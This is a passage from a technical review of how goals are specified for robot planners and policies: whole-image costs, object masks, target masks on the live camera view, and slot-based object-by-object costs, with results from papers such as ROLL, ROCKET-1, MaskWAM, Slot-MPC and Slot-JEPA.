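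*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this gap by using the whole-image cost to score the plans DINO-WM chose on 112 short Meta-World tasks, once on the real outcome and once on the predicted one. The cost was lower for a success than for a failure 94% of the time on real outcomes, but only 54% of the time on predicted ones, which is close to chance.

The 94% can be reconciled with the 51% that Liu and Ding found, also without prediction errors, because Jia and colleagues required both the hand and the object to end within 5 cm of their goals. A cost that mostly follows the arm does well by that standard. They found a similar drop in simulated kitchens, from 0.89 to 0.55 for one world model and from 0.97 to 0.38 for another, but those tasks mostly test reaching, and a robot that stood still would have solved 69 of the 90. These results show that the whole-image cost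 is good at detecting when a whole scene matches the goal, but it could still be nearly insensitive to a small object.

The same fall to chance could happen with masks. A planner searches for the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to find plans whose outcomes the world model overrates. When Jia and colleagues made the search four times larger, the predicted cost fell on 108 of the 112 tasks, but the number of successes went from 45 to 43. A mask changes which part of a prediction counts but doesn't correct the prediction. Until someone repeats the comparison with learned predictions, the scores in DOCK look like an upper limit on what each cost can achieve.

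### Earlier ways of removing the arm

Researchers had run into the dominance of the arm years earlier, with pixel-by-pixel costs. *Visual Foresight* (2018) describes a robot that planned by predicting video, and one remedy there was to let a person click on a point on the object and on the place where it should go. The cost was the expected distance between the two, added up over the steps of the plan:

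$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat d_t - d_g\|$$

where $\hat d_t$ is the predicted position of the chosen point at step $t$ and $d_g$ is its destination. Like the distance between mask centres, this falls as the object approaches, even if the goal is too far away to reach within the plan. The robot also had to find the chosen point again in each new camera image, and with several objects of the same colour it could pick the wrong one.

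Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *ROLL*, removed the arm and the background from the images altogether. Their agent learned a goal-conditioned policy by trial and error, with rewards that it computed from its own camera images. The removal worked like this:

1. Record 2,000 images of the robot moving at random over an empty table, and fit a model of the background to them.
2. Label whatever doesn't match the background as robot, since nothing else moves, and train a network on these labels to recognise the robot.
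3. Put the objects on the table. Subtract the background from each new image, then subtract the robot, and keep what is left.

A neural network called a variational autoencoder then compressed the picture of the remaining objects into a short vector from which it could reconstruct the picture. The reward was the negative squared distance between the vectors for the current image and the goal image. The policy still received an encoding of the full camera image, because it needed visual information about the arm to control it.

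ROLL masks the image before encoding it, while DOCK computes its weighted costs by encoding the full image first and masking the result. The order matters because a picture that is empty apart from one puck can be redrawn from its vector only if the vector contains the puck's position. The distance between two vectors can therefore reflect how far the puck has moved. Wang and colleagues plotted this distance against the object's true distance from its goal. In all five of their simulated tasks, the two agreed much better when the encoder received the masked image than when it received the whole scene.

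The tasks were opening a door, picking up a ball and three versions of pushing a puck. ROLL learned faster than Skew-Fit, an earlier method that encodes the whole image, and ended with better results on every task except the door, where the two were about equal. The difference was clearest when hurdles restricted the puck's path. When the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places, Skew-Fit often matched the arm's position and ignored the puck, while ROLL matched the puck's position.

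The arm often covers the puck while pushing it, which leaves the masked image almost empty. To address this, Wang and colleagues added a network with a memory of earlier frames. They trained it by erasing parts of the object from some frames and penalising any change in the resulting vectors. In a test that erased 85% of the object's pixels, the network reduced the error in the estimated puck position from 3.1 cm to about 1 cm. On the task with the most occlusion, the agent learned very poorly without the memory. A goal image has no earlier frames, so the memory can't recover an object hidden in it.

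The method needs a background that never changes, because a shadow that moved with the sun could show up as an object. The method also doesn't select among the objects that remain. If someone put the mug and the glass on the table after the background was recorded, both would stay in the picture and count in the reward.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, masked only the robot. A robot can sense its own joint angles, so with a calibrated camera it can calculate which pixels its body covers, without learning to recognise itself. Their goal cost has separate terms for the robot and for the rest of the scene:

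$$C = \lambda\,\|\hat r - r_g\| + \|\hat o_w - o_{w,g}\|$$

The first term compares the robot's predicted position with the one in the goal, and the second compares the images without the robot's pixels. Setting $\lambda$ to zero makes the arm's pose irrelevant, so the person can take the goal photograph with no robot in it, or with their own hand in its place. In one example of a robot carrying out a task correctly, the masked cost fell as the work progressed, but the ordinary pixel cost did not. The mask removes one incidental difference, the robot's appearance, and leaves everything else in the goal, including the shadows and the position of the glass. Because the masked cost still compares pixels at the same positions, it should give little direction while a small object is far from where it belongs.

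Designers can now get a mask without an empty table or a fixed background. *SAM 3* (2025), a model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", or an example image, and returns a mask for each matching object in a picture or video. Liu and Ding suggest that its predecessor, SAM 2, could supply the masks they took from the simulator. Some robot learning systems have also dropped the encoded goal pictures that ROLL uses. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Shahriar, Wang and colleagues use pretrained detectors to draw a new mask on the current camera view at every step, and their robot needs no goal image.

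## What can be asked for by marking the target in the current camera view?

Shahriar and colleagues give their robot a target mask instead of a goal image. The mask is a picture the same size as the robot's camera view, white where the target is and black everywhere else. In the table scene, a person who wanted the robot to reach for the mug would mark the mug where it stands now, without moving anything or taking a photograph.

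Some papers on robot navigation use the term "goal masking" to mean hiding the entire goal from the network, rather than selecting an object or region. *NoMaD* (2023) trains a single network both to travel to the place in a goal image and to explore without a goal, by hiding the goal in half of the training samples. *Embodiment-Agnostic Navigation Policy Trained with Visual Demonstrations* (2024) uses the same method.

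### A fourth channel

Shahriar and colleagues add the target mask to each colour image as a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue. The policy receives the three most recent images, each with its own mask. The mask also helps with steering, since a white patch near the left edge means the target is to the left.

They made the masks in three ways. In simulated arm tasks, they calculated the mask from the object's known position. For a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive to a coloured sticker on a wall, they filtered the image by colour. For real arms, they used Detic and Grounding DINO, two pretrained detectors that aren't limited to a fixed list of object categories. The masks were boxes around the target. Exact outlines worked slightly worse, possibly because a policy that receives the outline learns behaviour specific to particular shapes.

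The mask can also supply the reward for learning by trial and error. If $R'$ is the fraction of the image that the mask covers, the reward is

$$R^{\text{mask}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10R'}} - 1$$

The reward is about 0.05 when the target fills 1% of the view, 0.46 when it fills 10%, and 0.99 when it fills half. It rises fastest when the target fills little of the view, so small gains still raise it noticeably while the target is far away. Shahriar and colleagues also subtract 1 at every step to encourage the agent to reach the target quickly. Agents trained with this reward did about as well as agents rewarded based on their true distance to the target, which is hard to measure outside a simulator.

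The reward requires a camera that moves with the robot, because the target must look larger as the robot approaches. With the fixed camera above our table, the mug would look the same size however close the hand came, and the reward would fall once the arm covered the mug.

### Masks compared with other ways to name the target

In the main experiment, Shahriar and colleagues put three to five everyday objects on a simulated table and chose one as the target. A trial succeeded if the hand came within 10 cm of the target in 150 steps. They trained on fifteen objects and kept five for testing, and compared the mask with four other goal inputs:

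- a close-up picture of the target
- its coordinates in space
- a one-hot code, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place assigned to that object
- a text description encoded by CLIP

The agents with masks reached both trained and unseen objects in 99.9% of trials. Those with coordinates reached trained objects in 98.9% of trials and unseen objects in 98.8%, although a real robot would rarely have such exact coordinates. Agents given the other three inputs learned much less well. On the wheeled robot, coordinates gave slightly better final results than masks because they still give the sticker's location when it is out of view. The mask is then empty, so the agent first has to turn until the sticker appears.

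In an earlier study from the same research group, Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) report separate scores for three kinds of input (*Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*). A simulated arm had to grasp one of several objects, and contact with one side of the gripper counted as a success.

| Goal input | Five trained objects | Three unseen objects |
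|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 13% | 20% |
| Picture of the object | 62% | 28% |
| Perfect mask | 89% | 90% |

The one-hot code was unlikely to work for unseen objects, since their places in the list were always zero during training, so the comparison with pictures is more informative. To use a picture, the policy has to learn to recognise the pictured object in the camera view, and it had only five objects to learn from. With a mask, the object has already been identified, so the policy only has to learn to move towards a white patch. A picture-based policy trained on thousands of objects might close much of the gap, and Wang and colleagues suggest that more objects and longer training could help.

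### When a detector draws the mask

The perfect masks came from the simulator. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with masks from Grounding DINO, the policy still grasped objects from its training in 90% of trials. Success with unseen objects was 82% when the target was alone on the table, 79% with one other object and 67% with two. They attribute the decline to the detector, which marks the wrong object more often when more objects are present.

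The agent did far worse when trained with the detector's masks, with 21% success on trained objects and 22 to 28% on unseen ones. The reward in this study depended on the true distance to the target, so the agent got no reward for following the mask when the detector marked the wrong object. It may therefore have learned to rely on the mask less.

If the reward also comes from the mask, the agent can be rewarded for a false mask. Shahriar and colleagues trained a real Franka arm from scratch to reach four objects on a table. It learned to do so within 60,000 steps using masks from Detic. Grounding DINO often marked things that weren't the target, and with its masks the agent pursued the false rewards and never learned the task.

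Grounding DINO did well in their other real-world test, where the policy had been trained in simulation with perfect masks. A UR10e arm came within 15 cm of the target in 96% of trials with familiar objects and 92% with new ones. Grounding DINO therefore seems good enough for running a trained policy, at least on a tidy table, but risky as a source of masks during training.

### Letting a person or a model choose

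A target mask is most useful when the object is hard to identify in words. In *ROCKET-1*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for the video game Minecraft on recordings of human players. They made the masks by finding when a player interacted with an object and tracking that object back through earlier frames. They tested the policy on twelve tasks, such as hunting the sheep in the right-hand pen, where killing a sheep in the left-hand pen counts as a failure. Average success was 95% when a person marked the targets and 82% when Molmo, a vision-language model, pointed them out. The best of the other agents tested, which followed written instructions, averaged 19%.

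The masks had to be updated often. On two of the tasks, success was 84% and 82% when Molmo marked the target every three frames, but 0% and 3% when it marked the target every thirty frames (1.5 seconds of play). When a tracking model filled in the missing masks, success rose to 91% and 78%.

A policy can also learn to track the target from a single mask. *MaskWAM* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave a real robot one mask at the start of each task, made from a click, a box or a short phrase. The tasks included taking a particular item from a box of 16 tightly packed red cosmetics. The robot succeeded in 84.9% of trials, compared with 18.2% when it was given the target's coordinates as text. During training, the network also had to predict where the mask would be in future frames. Without this prediction training, success with a mask fell to 21.6%, so adding a mask to the input doesn't guarantee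 that a policy will use it.

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports that robot policies trained to follow written instructions often grasped whatever object was in front of them, even when the requested one was absent. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), a person selects the object by looking at it, and the instruction can be as general as "handover the outlined object".

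A person can't mark a target in the current camera view if it is out of sight. *ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) lets the person mark the target in a different view of the scene, such as their own. In one example, the person marked a hay bale behind a house. The agent could see only the house, but used it as a landmark and found the bale. To learn this, the policy was trained to predict where the target was in its own view and whether it was visible. Training on these two predictions raised average success on three tasks from 65% to 94%.

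In a follow-up paper, *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) continued training the agent by trial and error on about 100,000 generated tasks. This raised its average success rate from 7% to 28%. In a separate comparison, the agent succeeded in 48% of tasks whose target was hidden at the start.

The second view reintroduces a picture, but this one shows where the target is, not how the scene should end up. The rest of the picture can still influence the agent. When Cai and colleagues used a view from another Minecraft world, where a player was building a bridge, the agent stacked blocks and then began to build sideways. They take this as a sign that the agent was inferring what the scene meant. It also suggests that the agent was using more of the picture than the marked object, which Seo and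 Yoon tried to prevent in their own Minecraft agent.

### What the mask leaves unspecified

A target mask identifies an object, but it doesn't specify what to do with it. In the reaching experiments, the policy had learned only one thing to do. The goal test was

$$f(s) = 1 \quad\text{if the hand is within 10 cm of the marked object in state } s$$

and $0$ otherwise. This test accepts every state in which the hand is near the mug, including those where the mug has moved or fallen over. Here is how some other requests fare in the table scene:

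| Request | What the mask supplies | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | which object | the action |
| Pick up the left one of two identical mugs | which object | the action |
| Lift the mug by its handle | which object, or the handle if the mask covers only that | the action |
| Put the mug on the right | which object | the action and the destination |
| Put the mug beside the glass | one or both objects | the action and the relation "beside" |
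| Leave the glass where it is | nothing | the whole request |

ROCKET-1 receives the action, such as "approach", "use" or "mine", as a code separate from the mask. When Cai and colleagues wrote the code into the mask itself, success fell from 91% to 72% on one task and from 78% to 69% on another. They suggest that with a plain mask, the image-processing part of the network can apply what it learns about finding objects to every action.

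In the pick-up task of Shahriar and colleagues, the reward determined what the agent learned to do with the target. The agent earned the mask reward only while the target was between the gripper's fingers. Once both fingers touched the target, the mask went blank, and the agent earned a different reward for lifting the target to 30 cm above the table. Nine of eleven training runs ended with more than 90% success, compared with two of eleven for agents given coordinates and a distance reward. Because the height was fixed in the reward, a person using the trained robot couldn't ask for 20 cm by drawing a different mask.

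A mask can specify a destination if the policy has learned to treat it as one. One of ROCKET-1's tasks is to place an oak door next to a diamond block. The agent is already carrying the door, so marking the block and sending the code for placing is enough. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (Qi and Yang, 2026) uses several masks in a fixed order, for example one for the object and another for its destination. The network adds a different learned vector to the patch features under each mask to distinguish them. This would cover "put the mug there", but the policy still has to learn from demonstrations what to do with the second region. The masks also don't specify which way the mug should face.

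An agent can check whether it has reached a goal image by comparing the image with its current view, but a target mask provides no such test, which matters in longer tasks. In *MaskHarness-WAM*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2026) had a real robot move identical blocks in a prescribed order. Their system splits the instruction into steps and makes a new mask for each one. A vision-language model checks that the mask is on the right block before the robot moves, and later compares the scene with a picture from the start of the step to decide whether the step is finished. With four blocks, the robot completed the whole sequence in 84% of trials. Their own reimplementation of MaskWAM, which lacks these checks, completed it in 8%.

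### No goal picture, and no record of the glass

A mask on the live image can't introduce incidental differences, because there is no goal photo to compare with the current scene. The person doesn't have to park the arm, and afternoon shadows don't count as errors to correct. Changes in appearance can still make the policy fail, because it receives the full camera image. In Yu and colleagues' tests, success fell from 92.9% to 81.7% under unfamiliar lighting. The goal was still correct in those trials, so the weakness is in perception, and more varied training images could reduce it.

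The target mask does not protect the glass, however. Shahriar and colleagues would count a trial as a success if the hand ended near the target, even if the arm knocked over everything else on the table. An agent that learns from careful demonstrations may avoid other objects anyway, but only if it can see them. Qi and Yang therefore object to blanking out everything outside the masks. They leave the whole image visible and use the masks only as markers, so their policy can detect an unmarked obstacle and take the longer path shown in its demonstrations. In tests with added clutter, it succeeded in 59.7% of trials on average, compared with 41.0% for a similar policy without masks. Those scores measure whether the robot finished its task, which it could do even after pushing the clutter aside.

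## Does comparing scenes object by object make a goal partial?

A target mask requires a person or a detector to pick out the object. Other designs automatically divide the whole scene into objects and describe each one with its own vector, called a slot. The planner can then compare the predicted scene with the goal image slot by slot. In the table scene, the arm, the mug, the glass and the background would each have their own slot. These planners usually add up the differences over all the slots, so the goal is still the whole image, even though separate slots seem to provide most of what a partial goal needs.

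### How a model finds objects without labels

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method that most of these models use. It starts from a grid of patch features that also record where each patch is. The designer chooses the number of slots, $K$, and the model fills every slot with random numbers drawn from the same distribution. It then repeats four steps, three times in the original version:

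1. Compute a score $m_{ik}$ for how well patch $i$ fits slot $k$.
2. Divide each patch among the slots according to the scores. Slot $k$ gets the share $a_{ik} = e^{m_{ik}} / \sum_l e^{m_{il}}$.
3. For each slot, average the patch features $v_i$, weighted by its shares: $u_k = \sum_i a_{ik} v_i / \sum_i a_{ik}$.
4. Update each slot from its average $u_k$, using a small network that is the same for all slots.

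The second step makes the slots compete, because the shares of a patch add up to one and a slot can get more only if the others get less. Suppose a patch on the mug scores 2 with one of four slots and 0 with the other three. The first slot gets a share of 0.71, and the others get about 0.10 each. The first slot's average then moves towards the mug's features, so the mug's other patches tend to fit it better in the next round. Locatello and colleagues found that slots still mixed parts of several objects after one round but had begun to specialise by the second.

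The third step is the same pooling Liu and Ding used in DOCK, except that they took their masks from the simulator, whereas slot attention computes its own.

The model learns all this by reconstructing images. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, then blends the pictures according to the masks. Training penalises the squared difference between the blend and the original image. Each slot can hold only a limited description, so giving each object its own slot is usually efficient.

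However, this training doesn't require slots to correspond to objects. The method separated simple rendered shapes almost perfectly, but in one of five training runs on images of Tetris-like blocks, the model divided the picture into stripes. It also tended to spread a plain background across all the slots. If that happened in the table scene, even the mug's slot would contain some information about the tabletop.

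### Pairing slots that have no fixed order

The slots start as random draws from one distribution and go through the same network, so any slot can represent any object. Locatello and colleagues prove that shuffling the starting slots shuffles the final slots in the same way and changes nothing else. The mug may therefore be in slot 2 for the predicted scene and slot 3 for the goal image, and comparing slot 2 with slot 2 would then compare the mug with something else.

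The usual remedy is to compare every predicted slot with every goal slot and choose the pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose these are the squared distances for three of the slots in the table scene:

| Predicted slot | Goal slot 1 (glass) | Goal slot 2 (arm) | Goal slot 3 (mug) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arm) | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 (mug) | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 (glass) | 0 | 9 | 5 |

If we pair the slots in their given order, the total is 9 + 8 + 5 = 22. The best pairing matches arm with arm, mug with mug and glass with glass, for a total of 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The number of possible pairings grows from six for three slots to about 21 trillion for sixteen. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

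The model doesn't have the names in the table. It pairs slots only by how close their vectors are, so it can mix up two similar objects. If the scene contains two identical mugs, the planner could satisfy the goal by moving either one. That is fine if the person only wants the scene to look like the photograph, but not if one of the mugs is theirs.

### One term for each slot

Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026), in *Slot-MPC*, use this matching to plan for simulated robot arms. Their encoder is a video version of slot attention that starts each frame from the slots of the previous one. They trained it and the world model on recordings of random movements. The goal cost compares the predicted slots with those of the goal image:

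$$C_{\text{slots}} = \min_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\hat s_{\pi(k)} - s_{g,k}\|^2$$

Here $\hat s$ are the predicted slots, $s_g$ the goal slots, and $\pi$ a way of pairing them. With four clean slots for the table scene, the cost would be

$$C_{\text{slots}} = D_{\text{background}} + D_{\text{arm}} + D_{\text{mug}} + D_{\text{glass}}$$

where each $D$ is the squared distance between a predicted slot and its match.

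Comparing scenes object by object removes one advantage that large regions have in a patchwise cost. The arm used to contribute five times as many terms as the mug, and now each contributes one. The arm's term can still be larger if its vector changes more than the mug's.

The distance between slots may also fall gradually as the mug approaches its destination, because a slot can record position. But real slots also record colour, shape and lighting, so this distance may follow the mug's position only loosely, as it did with Liu and Ding's pooled features.

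But the sum still includes the arm and the background. To bring the cost to zero, the robot has to put its arm where it was in the photograph, and the slots have to match in whatever they record about the old shadows. In Vélez García and colleagues' terms, slots provide the separate entries that a query could switch on or off, and this cost leaves them all on. The planner could keep only $D_{\text{mug}}$, but someone would have to choose which slot to keep.

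In *Slot-MPC*'s tasks, the cost compares more than the objects that have to move. In the Stack task, where the robot has to put one cube on top of another, the four slots hold the background, the gripper and the two cubes. In the Square task, where it has to put a square nut on a peg, they hold the background, the gripper, the peg and the nut. Only the nut has to end up somewhere new, but the cost also compares the other three slots.

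In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov and colleagues also average the squared distance over all slots. On OGBench-Cube, one slot holds the cube, another the background, and a third the robot arm and its shadow. Success depends only on the cube, so the planner has to match two slots that don't count toward success.

### What the slots contributed in Slot-MPC

Spieler and colleagues compared their planner with DINO-WM and two other methods on 50 episodes of each task. One, Dreamer-v3, learns a world model and a policy by trial and error with rewards, and received no goal image. The other is a goal-conditioned policy trained to imitate recorded actions (behaviour cloning).

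| Method | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| DINO-WM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 64% | 56% | 30% | 0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 54% | 10% | 30% | 0% |

Slot-MPC and DINO-WM also search for actions differently, so the difference between their results may not be due to slots alone. Slot-MPC starts from actions proposed by a policy, which Spieler and colleagues trained on expert demonstrations, 200 for the Meta-World tasks (the first two) and 1,800 for the others. It then makes three small corrections to the actions, each in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. DINO-WM has no policy to start from and finds its plan by random sampling.

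The whole-episode test was also difficult for DINO-WM, whose predictions drift over long stretches. In one example, its world model predicted that the button would be pressed, but the real arm passed to the right of it. When the goal was only 25 steps away, DINO-WM reached it in 56% of trials on Button Press and 10% on Lever Pull, compared with 80% and 86% for Slot-MPC.

Spieler and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their system to see what each contributed:

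| Version | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Policy alone, without planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| One vector for the whole scene instead of slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| Planning without the policy | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling instead of small corrections | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Cost that compares slot masks | 58% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

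Slots made little difference on the first two tasks and a larger one on Stack and Square, where the robot has to handle separate objects. Most of this benefit may come from a better policy, so the results don't show that the slot-based goal cost is better. The policy and the planner use the same representation, and replacing the slots changes both. With slots, the policy alone succeeded more often on Stack and Square than the full system did without them. Planning added three successes in 50 episodes on Stack, two on Square and none on the other tasks.

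The version without the policy tests the cost more directly, and it never completed Stack or Square. Even the full system often stopped on the first two tasks with the arm close to its final pose but the button not fully pressed. Spieler and colleagues suggest adding intermediate goals or information about the robot's joints to fix this. The cost may also contribute, since the arm and background slots already match almost perfectly at that point and pressing the button the rest of the way changes the image little.

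In the last row of the table, the cost compares the masks of matched slots instead of their vectors. A mask has one number for each pixel, so a large region again contributes more terms to the sum than a small one. Spieler and colleagues found that this cost favoured the background and large objects. Planning with it did slightly worse on every task than using the policy without planning. They write that dividing the overlap of two masks by their combined area can reduce this bias, but they prefer comparing the slot vectors.

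Slots have a clearer advantage in speed. Slot-MPC describes a scene with four vectors of 128 numbers, under 1% of the size of DINO-WM's patch grid. It chose an action in about half a second, while DINO-WM took more than two minutes. Slot-MPC still took only four to five seconds when it used sampling instead of small corrections.

### Causal-JEPA and the loss from switching to slots

PushT allows a cleaner comparison between slots and patches. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) kept DINO-WM's predictor but replaced its patch features with slots, and success fell from 91% to 61%. Using a different type of predictor raised it to 76%, and changing the training as well raised it to 89%.

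The change was to hide whole objects from the predictor. In each training example, Nam and colleagues choose up to two of the four slots and remove their recent history, leaving only the earliest state so that the network can tell which object is missing. The network has to fill in the gaps as well as predict the next frame. If the T-shaped block is hidden, the network can't simply continue the block's motion and has to work out where it went from the pusher's movements. (They call this masking, but it is unrelated to a goal mask. The planner sees every slot.)

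The resulting planner came close to DINO-WM's success rate with about 1% as many input features, and planned more than eight times faster. Its goal cost uses Hungarian matching and covers all the slots. A whole-image goal suits PushT, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when part of the goal image is irrelevant.

Later slot studies build on this model. Nazirjonov and colleagues replaced its encoder with one trained to keep each object in the same slot over time, so the matching step is no longer needed. In their tests, cleaner slots led to more successful plans, up to a point. Neither improvement changes what a plan must achieve to get a low cost.

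### Fixed slots and moving masks

*Slot-JEPA* changes the cost itself. It extracts one set of slots for a task and uses the same set to describe the current view, the predictions and the goal image. What differs between images is the masks, which give the share $m_{ki}$ of each patch $i$ that belongs to slot $k$. Together they approximate the patch features:

$$z_i \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{ki}\, s_k$$

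The slots describe what is in the scene, and the masks describe where it is. If slot 5 represents the mug in the current view, it also represents the mug in the goal image, so the planner doesn't need to match slots. The world model predicts only the masks.

The cost compares only masks, so it leaves out some of what a whole-image cost includes. A mug that looks darker in the afternoon light adds nothing to the cost if its mask stays the same. But if the person had asked the robot to switch on a lamp, and the lamp's mask was the same on or off, leaving it off would add nothing to the cost either.

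The main part of the cost is the effort of moving one mask onto the other, as if each were a pile of sand spread over the patches:

$$\mathcal{T}(p,q) = \min_{t \ge 0} \Big[ \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}\,\|\xi_i - \xi_j\|^2 + \rho\,\text{KL}(t\mathbf{1}\,\|\,p) + \rho\,\text{KL}(t^\top\mathbf{1}\,\|\,q) \Big]$$

Here $p$ is the predicted mask, $q$ the goal mask, $t_{ij}$ the amount of mask moved from patch $i$ to patch $j$, and $\xi_i$ the position of patch $i$. The first term charges for distance. The other two charge for any part of a mask that disappears or appears from nowhere, at a price set by $\rho$. A strict transport cost would require both masks to have the same total size, which fails as soon as the arm covers half the mug. (The actual computation adds a smoothing term to find the transport plan quickly.)

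If the whole mask has to move in the row of ten patches, the transport cost falls from 0.36 when the object is at patch 2 to 0.01 when it is at patch 7, just as the cost of pooled features with position did. Slot-JEPA's cost also includes a patchwise difference between the masks.

On PushT, a two-dimensional task, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 92% of trials. DINO-WM succeeded in 74% with the goal image alone and 88% when the planner also received the goal state as numbers. With block shapes that weren't in the training data, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 58% of trials, and DINO-WM in 28% with the image alone and 40% with the goal state added.

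The robot tests used a simulated arm, three cameras and up to two successive goal images for each task. The comparison included V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2 that compares patch features, and a version of it with Slot-JEPA's predictor, which looks up similar transitions from earlier in the episode. These are the numbers of successes:

| Method | Reach (18) | Pick (30) | Rotate (30) | Place (30) | All (108) |
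|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 13 | 19 | 6 | 0 | 38 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 with Slot-JEPA's predictor | 16 | 22 | 13 | 12 | 63 |
| Slot-JEPA | 18 | 27 | 25 | 23 | 93 |

On the Rotate and Place tasks, the two patch-based planners, unlike Slot-JEPA, used the simulator's true target position to guide their search until the hand was within 30 cm of the target. That makes Slot-JEPA's lead more impressive. But Slot-JEPA begins each task with a short series of random actions, and forms its slots from the frames it collects during them, the first frame and the goal images.

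The new predictor accounts for 25 of the 55 extra successes. The other 30 come from the combination of slots, masks and cost. The transport term seems to be only part of the explanation. Without it, planning with the patchwise mask difference still succeeded in 82% of PushT trials and 16 of the 18 Reach cases, although in Reach the planner also had the goal pose.

*Slot-JEPA* also reports that its cost follows physical progress much better than patch distances do. When computed on real outcomes, the cost had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.89 with the distance to the goal, depending on the camera, compared with 0.35 to 0.53 for V-JEPA 2.1. But that distance measures the pose of the robot's hand and the opening of its gripper. The result therefore shows that the cost tracks the robot well, but leaves open how well it tracks the object, which is where whole-image costs fail.

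### Giving weight to whatever has to change

An appendix to *Slot-JEPA* describes a rule that comes close to choosing the relevant objects automatically. For each slot, the system measures how much the mask differs between a reference view and the goal image, and uses the result as a weight:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |q_{ki} - p^{\text{ref}}_{ki}|, \qquad w_k = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta_k}{\bar\Delta},\; 0.05,\; 5\right)$$

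$N$ is the number of patches, $p^{\text{ref}}_k$ is the slot's mask in the reference view, $q_k$ is its mask in the goal image, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average of $\Delta_k$ over all slots. The clip keeps each weight between 0.05 and 5. The cost is the weighted average of the slots' transport costs, and the patchwise mask difference uses the same weights. The weights are meant to keep unchanged background slots from dominating the cost.

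Suppose the current view of the table scene is the reference, and there are four slots with clean masks. The arm covers 30 patches, and the mug and the glass cover six each. In the goal image, the arm and the mug have moved to patches that show background in the current view, and the glass has not moved.

| Slot | Patches that differ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 72 | 2.00 |
| Arm | 60 | 1.67 |
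| Mug | 12 | 0.33 |
| Glass | 0 | 0.05 |

The rule almost removes the glass from the goal without anyone marking it, but it gives the parked arm five times the weight of the mug. The transport cost also grows with the size of a mask. If the arm and the mug have equally far to go, the arm therefore contributes 25 times as much to the total, which is worse than the factor of five in the patchwise cost. With more slots, the upper limit of 5 could reduce the imbalance somewhat.

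The rule gives a higher weight to whatever differs between the two pictures, whether the difference is a requested change or incidental. A glass that someone had moved since the photograph, for example, would get a higher weight. The robot tests didn't include this problem. Their goal images came from scripted recordings of successful attempts at the same tasks, so the arm's pose in each image was useful to copy.

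The glass is a bystander that should stay put, but it gets the lowest possible weight because it is already in the right place. The transport cost grows with the square of the distance. Ignoring the background, sliding the glass about 2.6 times as far as the mug is from its target would therefore add only as much to the cost as the mug's error does. A planner using these weights could prefer shoving the glass aside to leaving the mug slightly off target. An unweighted sum over the slots would count both errors equally.

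If the system recalculates the weights from each new camera view, the glass gets a higher weight once it has moved, and the planner then tries to put it back. This could undo a small slide, but it comes too late for a glass that has fallen off the table.

*Slot-JEPA* has a second mechanism that might protect the glass better. The system measures how much the world model predicts each slot's mask will change in a set of sample transitions. It labels slots that hardly change as static, combines their masks into a map of obstacles, and raises the transport cost for routes that cross them. This steers the agent around the walls in the two-room and maze tasks. The PushT and robot tasks don't use it.

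The glass on the table could count as an obstacle if it stayed still in the sample transitions, and the planner would then have a reason to move the mug around it. But the mug also stays still until the arm touches it, so by this test the mug could count as an obstacle too.

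## How can a goal name only some objects, or only some of their properties?

The slot-based costs in the previous section add up a difference for every object. A designer can turn such a sum into a partial goal by giving each object its own weight:

$$C = \sum_k w_k\, d(\hat s_k, g_k)$$

Here $\hat s_k$ describes object $k$ at the end of a plan, $g_k$ describes the same object in the goal image, and $d$ is the distance between the two descriptions. A weight of 1 for the mug and 0 for everything else gives the mug-only goal from the first section.

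The same can be done for properties. If each description is a list of numbers, the distance can weight them separately:

$$d(\hat s_k, g_k) = \sum_p v_{kp}\,(\hat s_{kp} - g_{kp})^2$$

If it doesn't matter which way a mug's handle points, the user can set the weight on the mug's orientation to zero. This only works if orientation has its own entry in the list of properties, but slots usually mix an object's position and appearance in one vector.

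### One object at a time

Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, built an agent called SMORL. Its image model, SCALOR, finds objects without labels and gives each one a "what" code for its appearance and a separate "where" code for its position and size.

SMORL sets its own goals during training. It picks an object from the first image of an episode, keeps the "what" code and draws a new "where" code from those in earlier recordings. To compute the reward, it looks for the object in the current image that most resembles the goal object, and measures how far that object is from where it should be:

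$$r = -\|\text{where}_{k^*} - \text{where}_g\|, \qquad k^* = \arg\min_k \|\text{what}_k - \text{what}_g\|$$

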